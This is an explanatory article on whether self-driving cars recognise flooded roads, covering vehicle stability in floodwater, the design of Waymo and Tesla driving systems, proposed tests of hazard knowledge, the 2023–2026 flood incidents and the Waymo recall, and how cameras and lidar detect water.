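# Do self-driving cars know that flooded roads are dangerous?

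## Floodwater, cars and what knowing a hazard would mean

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a car without a human at the controls. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with such systems, called robotaxis, in several American cities, and Tesla began a smaller service in Austin, Texas, in 2025. An ADS learns much of its behaviour from recorded driving, and deep water is rare in the recordings. In 2026 robotaxis, including one in San Antonio, drove into floodwater, in one case after detecting it. Whether such a system knows that a flooded road is dangerous depends on how water affects cars, how the system turns sensor readings into driving, and what counts as knowing.

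### What water does to a car

More than half of flood-related drownings in the United States happen when someone drives into hazardous floodwater, according to the National Weather Service's public safety campaign *Turn Around Don't Drown*. The water often looks shallow. Several things can go wrong in it, and they call for different responses from a driver.

Aquaplaning needs the least water. A tyre moving fast over a thin, even film cannot push the water aside quickly enough, so it rides up on the film and loses contact with the road. *Appropriate Safety Criteria for Vehicles* (Shand, Cox and colleagues, 2011), a review for Australia's flood engineers, treats aquaplaning separately from flooding because it generally happens at high speed in shallow water. The distinction matters for what a driver, human or machine, learns from wet roads, because slowing down stops aquaplaning but does not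 help a car that is about to float.

In deeper water the engine may stop, leaving the car stranded. An electric car has no air intake, but water can still reach its connectors and electronics. Some vehicles cope better than others. Shand and colleagues mention an Australian manual that tells emergency crews in four-wheel drives to accelerate until a bow wave forms, and to maintain it so that water stays out of the engine. Whether a stretch of road is traversable (whether the car can cross it without losing control, floating or stalling) therefore depends on the car as well as the water.

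Water starts to lift a car once it reaches the floor, because the closed cabin traps air. Smith, Modra and colleagues measured this effect on real cars at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in *Vehicle Stability Testing for Flood Flows* (2017). They stood each car in a tank, raised the water while keeping the cabin nearly dry, and winched the car sideways by its axle, recording the peak force needed to break the tyres' grip. For a Toyota Yaris weighing 1,045 kg, with a small driver's weight aboard, this took about 4.6 kilonewtons at the rear axle on a floor without standing water. The researchers put the start of the decline at a depth of about 0.2 m, but their readings for this case stay near 4 kilonewtons up to 0.35 m, then fall to 2.8 at 0.40 m and zero at 0.56 m. A Nissan Patrol, a four-wheel drive of about 2.5 tonnes, began to lose grip at around 0.45 m. A person could push it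 by hand in 0.95 m of water, according to UNSW's *How floodwaters can turn cars into death traps* (2016).

The rear wheels of a car in floodwater usually lift first, because the weight of the engine holds the front down. If the water is moving, the car then pivots on its front wheels, swings into line with the flow and often rolls off the road into deeper water.

A rough calculation suggests that a heavier modern car, weighing 2,200 kg, would float in about 0.43 m of water. The calculation treats the car's body as a sealed box with vertical sides, 8 square metres in plan, with its floor 0.15 m above the road. The box floats when it displaces its own weight. In fresh water, at 1,000 kg per cubic metre, that takes 2.2 cubic metres, so the bottom 2.2 ÷ 8 = 0.275 m of the box is below the surface. Adding the 0.15 m clearance gives a water depth of 0.425 m.

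The box model is pessimistic. The same calculation for the Yaris, using its full length and width, predicts that it will float at 0.31 m, but the real car didn't float until nearly 0.6 m. For the Patrol, the model predicts 0.78 m, and the measured depth was about 0.95 m. Real cars taper and let water into their wheel arches and engine bays, which is probably why they sink further before they float. So 0.43 m is better read as the depth at which floating becomes a worry than as a forecast. Cars lose grip before they float. At 0.30 m the box displaces 1,200 kg of water, so the tyres carry 1,000 kg instead of 2,200 kg. That leaves less than half the car's normal friction for braking, steering and resisting a current.

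The current is what turns a stranded car into a drowning. Smith and colleagues write the condition for a car to stay put as

μ × (W − B − L) > ½ × ρ × A × C × v²

The left side is the grip of the tyres, which is the friction coefficient μ times the force pressing them onto the road. That force is the car's weight W minus buoyancy B and any extra uplift L from the flow. The right side is the push of the water, which depends on its density ρ, the area A of the car's side that it strikes, a drag coefficient C and the square of the flow speed v. Doubling the speed quadruples the push. Deeper water increases the push by striking more of the car, and also reduces grip by taking weight off the tyres.

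Suppose the example car is 4.7 m long and stands side-on to the flow in 0.30 m of water, which pushes on it over that whole depth. Smith and colleagues used deliberately cautious values of 0.3 for μ and 2.0 for C. With those values and no uplift, the grip is about 2,900 newtons and the push is 1,410 × v² newtons. The two are equal when the water moves at roughly 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace.

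Flood engineers usually reduce all this to one number, the depth of the water D multiplied by its velocity V. Shand and colleagues proposed these limits for stationary vehicles:

| Class of vehicle | Deepest still water | Limit on D × V | Fastest flow at 0.2 m depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small passenger car (under 4.3 m and 1,250 kg) | 0.3 m | 0.3 m²/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Large passenger car (over 4.3 m and 1,250 kg) | 0.4 m | 0.45 m²/s | 2.25 m/s |
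| Large four-wheel drive (over 4.5 m and 2,000 kg) | 0.5 m | 0.6 m²/s | 3.0 m/s |

The last column follows from the others. A ceiling of 3 m/s applies to every class, mainly because people who abandon a vehicle have to be able to stand up in the water. The example car, with its low floor, belongs with the large passenger cars, and its sliding point (0.30 m × 1.4 m/s = 0.42 m²/s) falls just inside the limit for that class. Some of that agreement is luck, because the box is a crude model of a car.

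Shand and colleagues called their limits draft and interim because the limits were based mostly on scale models of cars from the 1960s and 1970s. The full-scale tests later suggested that the limits are conservative. The Yaris stayed stable until depth times speed reached about 0.5, against a limit of 0.3, and the Patrol until more than twice its limit. Smith and colleagues still recommended keeping the limits for the two classes they had tested. Some cars on the road are lighter and lower than the ones they used, and a laboratory tank has no surging flow, potholes or floating debris.

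Public warnings mostly don't say how fast the water is moving. According to the National Weather Service, 12 inches (30 cm) of rushing water can carry away most cars, and 2 feet (61 cm) can carry away SUVs and trucks. A brochure from the agency for the same campaign says that most motorists lose control in just six inches (15 cm), and that 18 to 24 inches of moving water will force a vehicle off the road. The agency's *Flood Safety for You and Your Family* gives 12 inches as the figure for a small car. These numbers differ slightly, as expected of rules of thumb that specify neither the water's speed nor the car's weight. The six-inch warning sounds exaggerated for a car in still water, but less so in fast water. Smith and colleagues put the smallest Australian cars at risk in 15 cm of water when the flow reaches three or four metres per second, as it can over bridges and causeways.

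Moving water can scour out the roadbed, a danger that no depth threshold covers and that drivers cannot see from the surface. Floodwater is also often too murky to show its depth, and even trained people struggle to judge its speed by eye. For these reasons, Smith and colleagues discourage drivers from using the stability table at the roadside and advise them to stay out of floodwater.

### How a driving system is built

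An ADS gets its raw readings from cameras and, in many systems, from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses). Its driving policy turns what the car senses into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers connect the sensors to the driving policy in two broad ways.

A modular system has separate parts for separate jobs. Perception finds and labels what is around the car, prediction estimates where other road users will go, and planning picks a path. Each part may be a trained network or a set of hand-written rules. In early systems, programmers also chose what information the parts passed to one another. The record for a nearby vehicle might hold its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. These explicit records make faults easy to trace, but if the description that reaches the planner has no entry for standing water, the planner cannot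 respond to it, however clearly the water appears in the camera image.

In an end-to-end system, one trained network, or a chain of networks trained together, turns sensor data into driving commands. Training compares the system's output with a desired result, often what a human driver did in the same situation, and uses the error to adjust all the layers together. Nobody has to decide in advance which facts about a scene matter. The weakness is that training favors representing water only to the extent that water affected the driving, or whatever else the engineers trained the network to produce.

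Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* rebuts the popular view that Waymo uses rules and Tesla uses learning, drawing partly on an interview with Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that a system made of several modules can be trained end-to-end. The confusion comes from treating the term as the name of a layout.

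Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system with three large learned components. The first is a network that combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The second is a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text and can describe a scene and answer questions about it. Waymo's version draws on Google's Gemini. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. During training, error signals flow back through all three components. Waymo uses a burning vehicle ahead to show what the vision-language model adds. The lane may be physically clear, but the model can still contribute a signal to turn round or take another route. A flooded lane can pose the same kind of problem, because nothing solid blocks it.

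Waymo still uses limits set by engineers. The networks also produce explicit lists of objects and road features, which engineers can check, and a separate onboard layer checks each path before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that layer AI-based, so it too is partly learned, but it holds the proposed path to hard physical constraints and traffic laws. Waymo's description of the layer mentions collisions and broken limits but not water. Such a check can stop a car at a flood only if an earlier component has marked the flood as something a path must not cross.

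Tesla's system relies more on a single network. In 2024 Tesla announced in its release notes that one end-to-end network had replaced 300,000 lines of hand-written C++ code for city streets, according to MarkLines, an automotive information service. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* describes an example from Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work. He says that deciding whether to drive around a puddle is a small value judgement that a network can learn from human drivers but that programmers would struggle to write down. That may well be right about puddles, where a wrong choice leads to a splash or a slightly awkward swerve. It is weaker evidence that a network can learn to handle water deep enough to float the car, because few of those drivers will have encountered it.

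Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's case to European regulators, describes a core network that imitates human driving, supplemented by driver monitoring, system limits that depend on context, and warnings to the driver. Tesla also counts how often automatic emergency braking activates while the network is driving, so the braking system stays on too.

The companies still differ mostly in sensing, explicit intermediate outputs and independent checks. Waymo uses lidar, radar, cameras and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, traces this difference to Tesla's decision in 2016 to do without lidar. A legal difference also affects how to interpret any incident. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla sells to car owners, is not an ADS in the sense used here. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW, which approved it, classes it as driver assistance. Under that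 classification the human driver remains responsible throughout, so when a car using it enters a flood, both the software and the driver have failed to stop it.

### Four tests of knowing

A person who knows that flooded roads are dangerous can presumably see the flood, tell it from a puddle, say what would happen to the car, and turn round. Even people can have some of these abilities without the others. Smith and colleagues cite a study of Australian flood deaths by Haynes and others, in which most victims were aware of the flood but the depth and speed of the water surprised them. In Tucson, Arizona, summer storms regularly flood the streets. Residents there ranked danger to life as their main reason for not crossing and the car ahead making it through as their main reason for crossing, according to *Better information, and more of it, can improve driver safety*, a summary of research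 funded by the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency.

In a machine, each of these abilities may come from a different component, or may be missing. So it helps to ask about each one separately and say what observation would show whether the machine has it.

Detecting water is the easiest part to check. Engineers can show the system roads with and without standing water, including wet asphalt, mirror-like reflections and night scenes. They can then count how often it marks the water, from how far away, and how often it gives a false positive, a report of a hazard where there is none. Distance matters because the car has to stop before it reaches the water. From 50 km/h, braking at a moderate 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 24 m. Some end-to-end networks have no output labelled "water". For these, engineers can train a small classifier on the network's internal activity and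 test whether it can identify the scenes with standing water. Success would show that the network contains this information, but not whether it uses the information to drive.

Judging whether a car can drive through water takes more than detecting it. A useful experiment would show the system scenes that look much alike but differ in measured depth, say 0.05 m and 0.50 m, with enough context (a kerb, a half-covered wheel, a dip in the map) for a careful observer to tell them apart. To pass, the system must give different answers for the two depths. Its answers should also depend on the vehicle, since 0.6 m of water floats a Yaris but leaves a Patrol with more than half its grip at the rear. When murky water hides both the depth and the roadbed, the system should recognise that it cannot tell whether the water is passable and treat that as reason enough to stay out. A system that treats unknown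 depth as zero depth fails this test even if it detects water perfectly.

Another test is whether the system can predict what would happen if the car entered the water, regardless of what it decides to do. Some developers build world models, which are generative models that predict what a car's sensors would register next, given its actions. One could give such a model a scene in which the car enters half a metre of water with a strong cross-current, and examine the next few seconds it generates. The model has captured something true about floods if the rear swings downstream and the steering loses most of its effect, but if the car just splashes through, the model has learned what puddles look like. The forecast could be checked against the winch measurements from the UNSW tank. A policy that goes straight from images to steering may contain no forecast that anyone can inspect, in which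 case the result is "unknown".

Acting on the prediction, in floods unlike any seen before, is the most demanding of the four and the one that matters to a passenger. Success on familiar floods is poor evidence, because the system may have learned to stop for barricades, flashing lights or a queue of halted cars rather than for the water. Testers therefore need to use floods kept out of training, in a simulator or on a closed course, and change one thing at a time: remove the barricade, make brown water clear, move the scene to an unfamiliar city at night, or add a truck ahead that gets through. To pass, a system must stop before the water's edge or take another route in every version, and still drive through ordinary puddles. The test mainly measures how well the system handles distribution shift, which is the difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it encounters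 in use.

Arguably, only the last of these matters, and a hand-written rule could pass it. A car that refuses to enter standing water above a set depth doesn't need to predict its own drift, and the researchers who measured the forces on flooded cars give human drivers the same kind of rule. But someone has to choose the depth, and the car has to estimate it early enough to stop, even at night and through brown water. A rule against entering any water at all would make the taxi stop at every puddle, while a higher threshold would require the car to judge depth through a murky surface.

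## Robotaxis and Teslas that met deep water, 2023 to 2026

Cars have encountered real floods in situations that roughly resemble these tests, but nobody varied the depth or removed the barricade for comparison. The companies have released very little of the data their cars recorded, so in most cases the public can see what a car did but has to guess what it sensed.

### Two Teslas with drivers on board

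In 2023 a Tesla passed a flood warning at about 60 mph (97 km/h) and aquaplaned. It was running FSD Beta, an earlier version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), with a human driver supervising. The account rests largely on the owner's video, which can show the road and the car's motion but not what the network detected. The video would look the same whether the software missed the water altogether or detected it and treated it as ordinary wet road.

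At that speed, a car braking moderately needs about 90 m to stop. Warnings are meant to give drivers that distance. A system that doesn't use them has to recognise the water itself from 90 m away, which is hard when the water lies flat and reflects the sky. But the case shows only software driving too fast for a wet road, so it is weak evidence about what the same software would do at water deep enough to float the car.

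In the second report, from February 2026, a Tesla headed for a lake. As in the first, a driver was supervising and the evidence is mostly the owner's video. The lake is an odd test of whether a car recognizes flooding, because it is always there and appears on maps. The car could have followed a bad route or misjudged where the road ended, and neither mistake has much to do with judging the water's depth.

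Owners' videos are also a biased sample, because people post the drives that frightened them, and there is no matching count of flooded roads where the software slowed or stopped as it should. When a supervising driver takes over, nobody learns whether the software would have braked a second later.

### San Antonio, 20 April 2026

The San Antonio case is better documented than the others because a robotaxi has no driver to take over and its operator has to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety. Waymo gave its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA.

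Heavy rain fell on San Antonio on Monday 20 April. Two flash flood warnings were in effect, both with a threat level of "considerable", according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. An empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected what the recall report calls "potentially untraversable flood water", slowed down but kept going. The flood swept it into Salado Creek. Waymo recovered the car near Pletz Park that Friday, after the city's park police let the company onto a trail along the creek, GovTech reported. The recovery took most of the day.

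Soon after the event, a company spokesman said that "one of our unoccupied vehicles was caught in the rising waters", which suggests that the water rose around the car. According to the recall report, the car detected the water before driving into it. Both accounts may be true if the water was still rising as the car drove in, but only the second bears on what the system had detected.

Waymo's filing doesn't give the depth of the water, the speed of the current, how much the car slowed, or how far away it was when it detected the flood. The detection distance matters because a car braking moderately from 40 mph needs about 40 m to stop. If the system first detected the water at 20 m, the car might have entered slowly only because it didn't have enough room to stop. The defect statement makes this unlikely, because it describes how the whole fleet tended to respond, not a single late detection.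 Waymo wrote that on higher-speed roads its vehicles "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that may be untraversable. Waymo did not explain this tendency. One possible reason is that stopping in a fast lane risks a collision from behind.

The phrase "potentially untraversable" is also ambiguous. The software may have made that judgement on the road, or Waymo's staff may have later applied the phrase to something the software had detected only as "water". The first reading is more natural, since the defect statement describes the vehicle as "detecting" an untraversable lane. But "potentially" could mean that the system was nearly certain, that it labels every large puddle this way, or anything in between.

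Other Waymos had already had trouble with water in Texas. A few weeks before, one got stuck in a mildly flooded crossing in San Antonio and needed a tow, according to Futurism's *Call of the Puddle*. SFist (2026) reported that videos from Austin showed Waymos stalling after driving onto flooded streets. Futurism also describes footage of the opposite error, in which a Waymo stopped in the middle of a busy Austin road because of a shallow puddle and held up traffic. If a system makes both errors, making it more or less cautious overall would reduce one but increase the other, so reducing both would take a better estimate of depth.

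### The recall

A safety recall formally notifies the regulator that a product has a safety defect, and for an ADS the repair is often a software update. Waymo's Safety Board decided on this recall on 24 April, the same day that the company was pulling its car out of the creek. The recall covers 3,791 of Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, produced from 17 March 2022 to 20 April 2026. Waymo put the share with the defect at 100 percent, meaning that any of its driverless cars, not just the one in San Antonio, might have done the same.

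The sources give three different dates for the filing. Waymo gave 30 April, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*. The regulator's acknowledgement gives 1 May, and the published report gives 6 May. The 6 May date may be that of a corrected version, though neither document explains the difference.

Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field blank in the published report. So the public record establishes that the cars slowed and didn't stop, but not which part of the system was responsible. The perception networks may have assigned too little confidence to the flood. The driving policy may have learned from human drivers to slow down for water and then drive through it. Or engineers may have written a rule that called for slowing. These faults would need different repairs, and only the first would count against the system's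 ability to detect or judge water.

Waymo acted on the day of the incident. It narrowed the operational design domain, meaning the places, weather and road types in which the system is approved to drive, by adding weather-related limits and changing the cars' maps. Every affected vehicle had the new limits by the end of 20 April. They lower the chance that a car will meet a flood on a fast road, but Waymo described no change in this interim remedy to what a car does once it has met one. The end of the "production" period reflects this, because a recalled system differs from a corrected one in where and when it may drive.

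Waymo wrote only that it was developing a final remedy. NHTSA replied on 11 May in a letter with the subject line *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The agency noted that Waymo had not supplied a remedy and required the company to describe one in an amended report.

### Atlanta, 20 May 2026

A month after the interim limits took effect, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the Wednesday afternoon rush hour. An empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road and got stuck, according to Claims Journal (2026). Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) described footage of one of the company's cars stopped in water almost up to its headlights. Headlights on most cars are 0.6 m or more above the road, so the water was probably around half a metre deep. In the rough calculation, a 2,200 kg car started to float at a shallower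 depth, 0.43 m.

Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, was riding in another Waymo that day. Her commute normally takes 20 minutes, but it took two and a half hours because the car got stuck three times. She described each stop to her own newspaper (AJC, 2026).

The first came when the car tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church parking lot. A customer service agent had to reverse it out. A cautious system pulls over when conditions are bad, so the failure here was in the fallback. The process that picked the parking lot either did not detect the standing water or did not treat it as a reason to avoid the lot.

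About 15 minutes later, near Morehouse College, the car drove into a flooded road at normal speed. It jerked, stopped for five to ten minutes, and then pulled out of the water by itself. In San Antonio, by contrast, the car slowed. The system may have failed to detect the water, or it may have classed it as passable, which would have been partly right, since the car eventually got through.

The third stop was under a bridge near Mechanicsville. Both lanes had water in them, but cars in the left lane were getting through fairly easily. The Waymo took the right lane, where the water was deeper, and got stuck, and an agent again had to reverse it out. This happened to resemble the experiment with matched scenes of different depth, since the lanes differed in depth and the moving cars showed which one was passable. A lane choice can have other reasons, such as an upcoming turn, so this one doesn't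 prove that the system misjudged the depth. It does suggest that the system gave depth too little weight.

Knudsen said she was surprised that the car could not sense the water ahead. But the San Antonio report shows that a Waymo can detect water and drive into it anyway, and a passenger cannot tell whether the car did that or failed to detect the water.

Waymo told the AJC that measures against flooding were in place after the recall, but that the storm was so sudden that streets flooded before any flash flood advisory went out. The company added that National Weather Service alerts are only one of the inputs to its weather monitoring. San Antonio had two warnings on the day of its incident, but FOX Weather does not give their times, so it is unclear whether they came before the car reached the water. If they did, a stricter response to alerts could have kept that car off the road, but it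 would not have helped the cars in Atlanta, which had to rely on their own sensors.

The newspaper then asked how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a broken water main. Waymo did not answer. Weather monitoring would not detect a burst pipe, so the car would have to recognise the deep water on its own.

It is also unclear whether the Atlanta incidents show the same defect as the recall. Waymo's defect statement covers "higher speed roadways" without giving a threshold, and nobody has published the speed limits on the Atlanta streets. A parking lot is not a higher speed roadway, so either the problem was wider than the recall described or the cars had a separate difficulty with water at low speed. Waymo promised afterwards to improve its system's ability "to detect and avoid flash flood conditions", and Quartz (2026) reported that the company was updating its software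 for detecting flooded roads. Both descriptions include detection, which Waymo had treated as working in its recall report. Detection may have failed in Atlanta, or the press statement may just have been loosely worded.

Waymo said only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and "a handful" of others were held up for a time. It stopped service there for a week. San Antonio had been without service since late April, and Waymo also paused in Austin, Dallas and Houston. Semafor counted six cities in all and linked the suspensions to cars driving on flooded roads, but Quartz reported that Waymo stopped in Dallas and Houston as a precaution ahead of forecast storms.

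By 27 May Waymo had resumed service in all the paused cities, according to a follow-up in AJC (2026). Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, told the paper that this was premature and that regulators should first make companies show that their cars drive safely in bad weather. Her firm has a stake in the matter, but when the cars went back on the road, Waymo had not publicly shown that they would now stop at a flood.

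### San Francisco, November 2026

Six months later the cars mostly made the opposite mistake. On the morning of 18 November a storm flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco, and water spouted from the manholes. At about 10:20 a Waymo stopped in front of the spouting water at the corner of Cole Street and stayed there. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that it was blocking one of the few passable lanes. Julia Daniel, who filmed it, complained to Waymo that the car was sitting in the shallowest flooded lane.

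The video doesn't show enough to judge whether the car was wrong to stop. Other drivers evidently thought the lane was passable, but a car that cannot tell how deep the water is has good reason to stay out, and water coming up through the manhole may have shifted the cover. The Waymo's clearer mistake was to remain stopped, where it became an obstacle. A careful human driver would have turned off, pulled to the side or crept through the shallow part behind the others.

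The same morning, Edward Frazer had been in another Waymo for an hour and a half, going from North Beach to Mission Bay, and still hadn't arrived. By his count the car had pulled over at least ten times at flooded streets, and he could no longer get through to customer support. A video he posted shows the car stopped with water pooled in front of it. Frazer said he had taken about 500 rides and that this was by far the worst. But his car handled the flooding considerably more safely than Knudsen's, because there is no sign that it drove into deep water.

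At least one other Waymo fared worse and was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, according to the Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. The entry relies on press reports and doesn't establish whether the car drove into water or the water rose around it. At about 10:35 the fire department rescued two people from human-driven cars stuck in floodwater nearby, where Bayshore Boulevard meets Alemany Boulevard. The water reportedly reached about three feet (0.9 m) in one low-lying part of the Mission District.

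Shortly after 11 a.m., Waymo notified riders through its app that service had stopped because of the weather. Company officials said they had tracked the storm for hours and cut back operations before stopping completely, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). But Frazer's ride must have started at about 8:50, so the company was still carrying passengers while the streets were flooding. Waymo stopped all service about 40 minutes after the Oak Street car began blocking traffic.

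Waymo acted earlier the next time, shutting down its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November because of forecast storms and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked everyone to avoid nonessential travel, which made the decision easy. The shutdown therefore didn't test the cars' ability to recognise dangerous water.

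### The final remedy, as of December 2026

By early December 2026, seven months after NHTSA had asked Waymo for an amended 26E026 report and a final remedy, there was no public sign of either. Waymo may have filed something that drew no attention. It could also have improved its software without telling the regulator that this was the remedy. Its cars in San Francisco stopped at water instead of slowing and driving in, which would fit such a change, but this is weak evidence because they were on city streets and the defect concerned faster roads.

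There is also little evidence of a federal investigation into the flood incidents. SFist, citing Bloomberg, reported in May that regulators had opened one before the recall, after reports of Waymos entering flooded streets. NHTSA's published papers don't confirm this. Waymo's chronology in the recall report goes from the San Antonio event to the new limits and then to the Safety Board's decision. Neither it nor the agency's letter mentions an inquiry. One possible explanation for the discrepancy is that the regulator asked questions informally.

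Waymo's other recalls suggest that a final remedy for floods would be little more than a reason to test the cars again. Waymo did file a software remedy for cars that drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists better recognition of the zones and lower speeds near them, and Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. News of two further recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, came on 30 November. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November, NHTSA had also begun to examine whether an earlier update had stopped Waymos from passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents took place after the date on which Waymo said it had fully deployed that update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall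 query*.

### Which test each car failed

The table sorts the cases by the four tests. "Unknown" means that the public evidence fits either answer.

| Case | Detected the water | Judged whether it was passable | Predicted what would happen | Acted safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No, aquaplaned at about 60 mph |
| Tesla near a lake, February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently not |
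| San Antonio, 20 April 2026 | Yes | Partly, "potentially untraversable" | Unknown | No, slowed and drove in |
| Atlanta, empty car, 20 May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No, drove in and got stuck |
| Atlanta, Knudsen's car, 20 May 2026 | Unknown | Probably not, took the deeper lane | Unknown | No, got stuck three times |
| San Francisco, Oak Street, 18 November 2026 | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Partly, stayed out but blocked a lane |
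| San Francisco, Frazer's car, 18 November 2026 | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently, kept pulling over |

San Antonio is the only incident with a document that distinguishes what the car detected from how it acted, and the failure there was clearly in how it acted. The other cars that drove into water may have acted unsafely because they didn't detect it. The two San Francisco cars very likely detected something, because they stopped where the water was, but they may have been responding to halted traffic or spray from a manhole. A stop on a calm, dark, flooded street would be better evidence that the cars can detect floodwater.

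The last column, on acting safely, is also lopsided. A system fails after one bad outcome, but we can't count a good outcome as a pass unless the flood was unlike any in the training data, and only Waymo knows what its training data contained. The prediction column is empty because neither company has published its onboard logs, which would contain any forecast the system made of what the water would do to the car.

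## What cameras, lidar and radar can tell about water on a road

A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 40 m to stop from 40 mph, plus another 9 m if its brakes take a plausible half second to act. Its sensors therefore have to detect the water from about 49 m away. From 60 mph, with the same assumptions, the distance is 103 m.

### The view from 50 metres

A sensor 2 m above the road views water 50 m ahead at an angle of only 2.3 degrees below horizontal. A pool that starts there and stretches 10 m along the road spans less than 0.4 degrees vertically. In a camera with 1,200 rows of pixels covering 32 degrees, the pool is about 14 rows high. If it started 10 m away, it would be about 210 rows high.

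The shallow angle also turns water into a mirror. The Fresnel equations give the share of light that a smooth surface reflects, and Nguyen, Milford and Mahony (2017), in *3D tracking of water hazards with polarized stereo cameras*, apply them to water on roads. The share depends on the light's polarisation, meaning the direction in which the light wave vibrates. Let θ be the angle between the light and the vertical, here 87.7 degrees, and let n be the refractive index of water, about 1.33. Then

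R(horizontal) = [(cos θ − √(n² − sin² θ)) ÷ (cos θ + √(n² − sin² θ))]²

R(upright) = [(n² cos θ − √(n² − sin² θ)) ÷ (n² cos θ + √(n² − sin² θ))]²

Here "upright" means that the light vibrates in the vertical plane that contains its path. Unpolarised light is an equal mixture of the two, so its share is their average. For a sensor 2 m above the road, the equations give these values:

| Distance to the water | Viewing angle | Horizontal light mirrored | Upright light mirrored | Unpolarised light mirrored |
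|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 21.8° | 19% | 3% | 11% |
| 10 m | 11.3° | 41% | 20% | 30% |
| 20 m | 5.7° | 64% | 45% | 54% |
| 50 m | 2.3° | 83% | 72% | 78% |

At 50 m, a sensor receives mostly reflections of the sky, trees, buildings and headlights. At 5 m, the inside of the water becomes visible, but only a car travelling at about 10 mph or less can stop in that distance. These figures are for calm water; wind and raindrops roughen the surface and blur the reflections.

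### Cameras

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) was working on water detection by the early 2000s so that robotic vehicles could cross open country without driving into ponds. Rankin, Matthies and Huertas (2004), in *Daytime Water Detection by Fusing Multiple Cues for Autonomous Off-Road Navigation*, concluded that the hue of water is hard to predict. It depends on the water's depth and sediment, the sky, nearby shadows and whether the water is moving. A single puddle can look bright where it reflects the sky and dark where it lies in shade.

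They therefore combined several cues, using 25 pairs of images that came mostly from army bases. Sky reflected in water is bright and pale, so the software marked pixels with at least 73 percent brightness and at most 27 percent colour saturation. Snow, white rocks and overexposed patches also meet these criteria. The software also looked for unusually smooth areas, but some dirt roads are just as smooth. The most distinctive cue came from stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing the views of two cameras. A tree reflected in a puddle appears about as far away as the real tree but below the ground, as if the road had a deep hole in it. The software accepted that cue by itself, but it required the colour and smoothness cues to occur together.

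Rain also makes a city street smooth and shiny, so a system using those two cues would probably mistake a lot of harmless wet asphalt for water. Waymo (2022) lists reflections from wet roads among the effects of weather on its system.

Later JPL work used the way water's appearance changes with distance. *Water Detection Based on Sky Reflections* (Rankin and Matthies, 2010) describes software for detecting water roughly 20 to 100 m away. It works out which patch of sky a piece of ground would mirror if it were water, then compares the two colours. Rankin, Matthies and Bellutta tested the method on three approaches to a pond, under clear, overcast and cloudy skies. The detection rate was 100 percent whenever the vehicle was more than 7 m from the water's edge, and the false positive rate never rose above 0.58 percent. Closer in, the colour coming out of the water outweighs the reflected sky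 (Rankin and Matthies, 2010, *Daytime water detection based on color variation*). For that range, JPL wrote a separate detector that, according to Tech Briefs, searches for the large but even variation in colour across a pool.

A pond in the open is close to the best case for detecting water, because it has plenty of sky to reflect. Water in a street also reflects buildings, trees and other cars. NASA's *Detection of Water Hazards for Autonomous Robotic Vehicles* (2006) shows the effect of such reflections in images of a reservoir in Denver. A colour classifier labelled all the water correctly when the surface was rippled, but labelled the reflected trees as vegetation when it was still.

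Movement is another possible cue. Mettes, Tan and Veltkamp (2015), in *Water Detection through Spatio-Temporal Invariant Descriptors*, subtract the dominant colours and reflections from a video, then look for the regular flicker of ripples at fixed points in the image. Ordinary motion tracking fails on water because it assumes a matt surface under even light. The ripple method suits a surveillance camera better than a car because it appears to use signals 200 frames long. At 30 frames a second, that is nearly seven seconds, during which a car at 40 mph travels about 120 m.

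### Lidar

Lidar supplies its own light, so it works as well at night as by day. But water returns little of that light, because it absorbs most of a near-infrared pulse or reflects it away from the receiver, according to *Scalable Surface Water Mapping up to Fine-scale using Geometric Features of Water* (2023), a paper on surveying from aircraft. A flooded stretch of road therefore appears in the data mainly as a gap.

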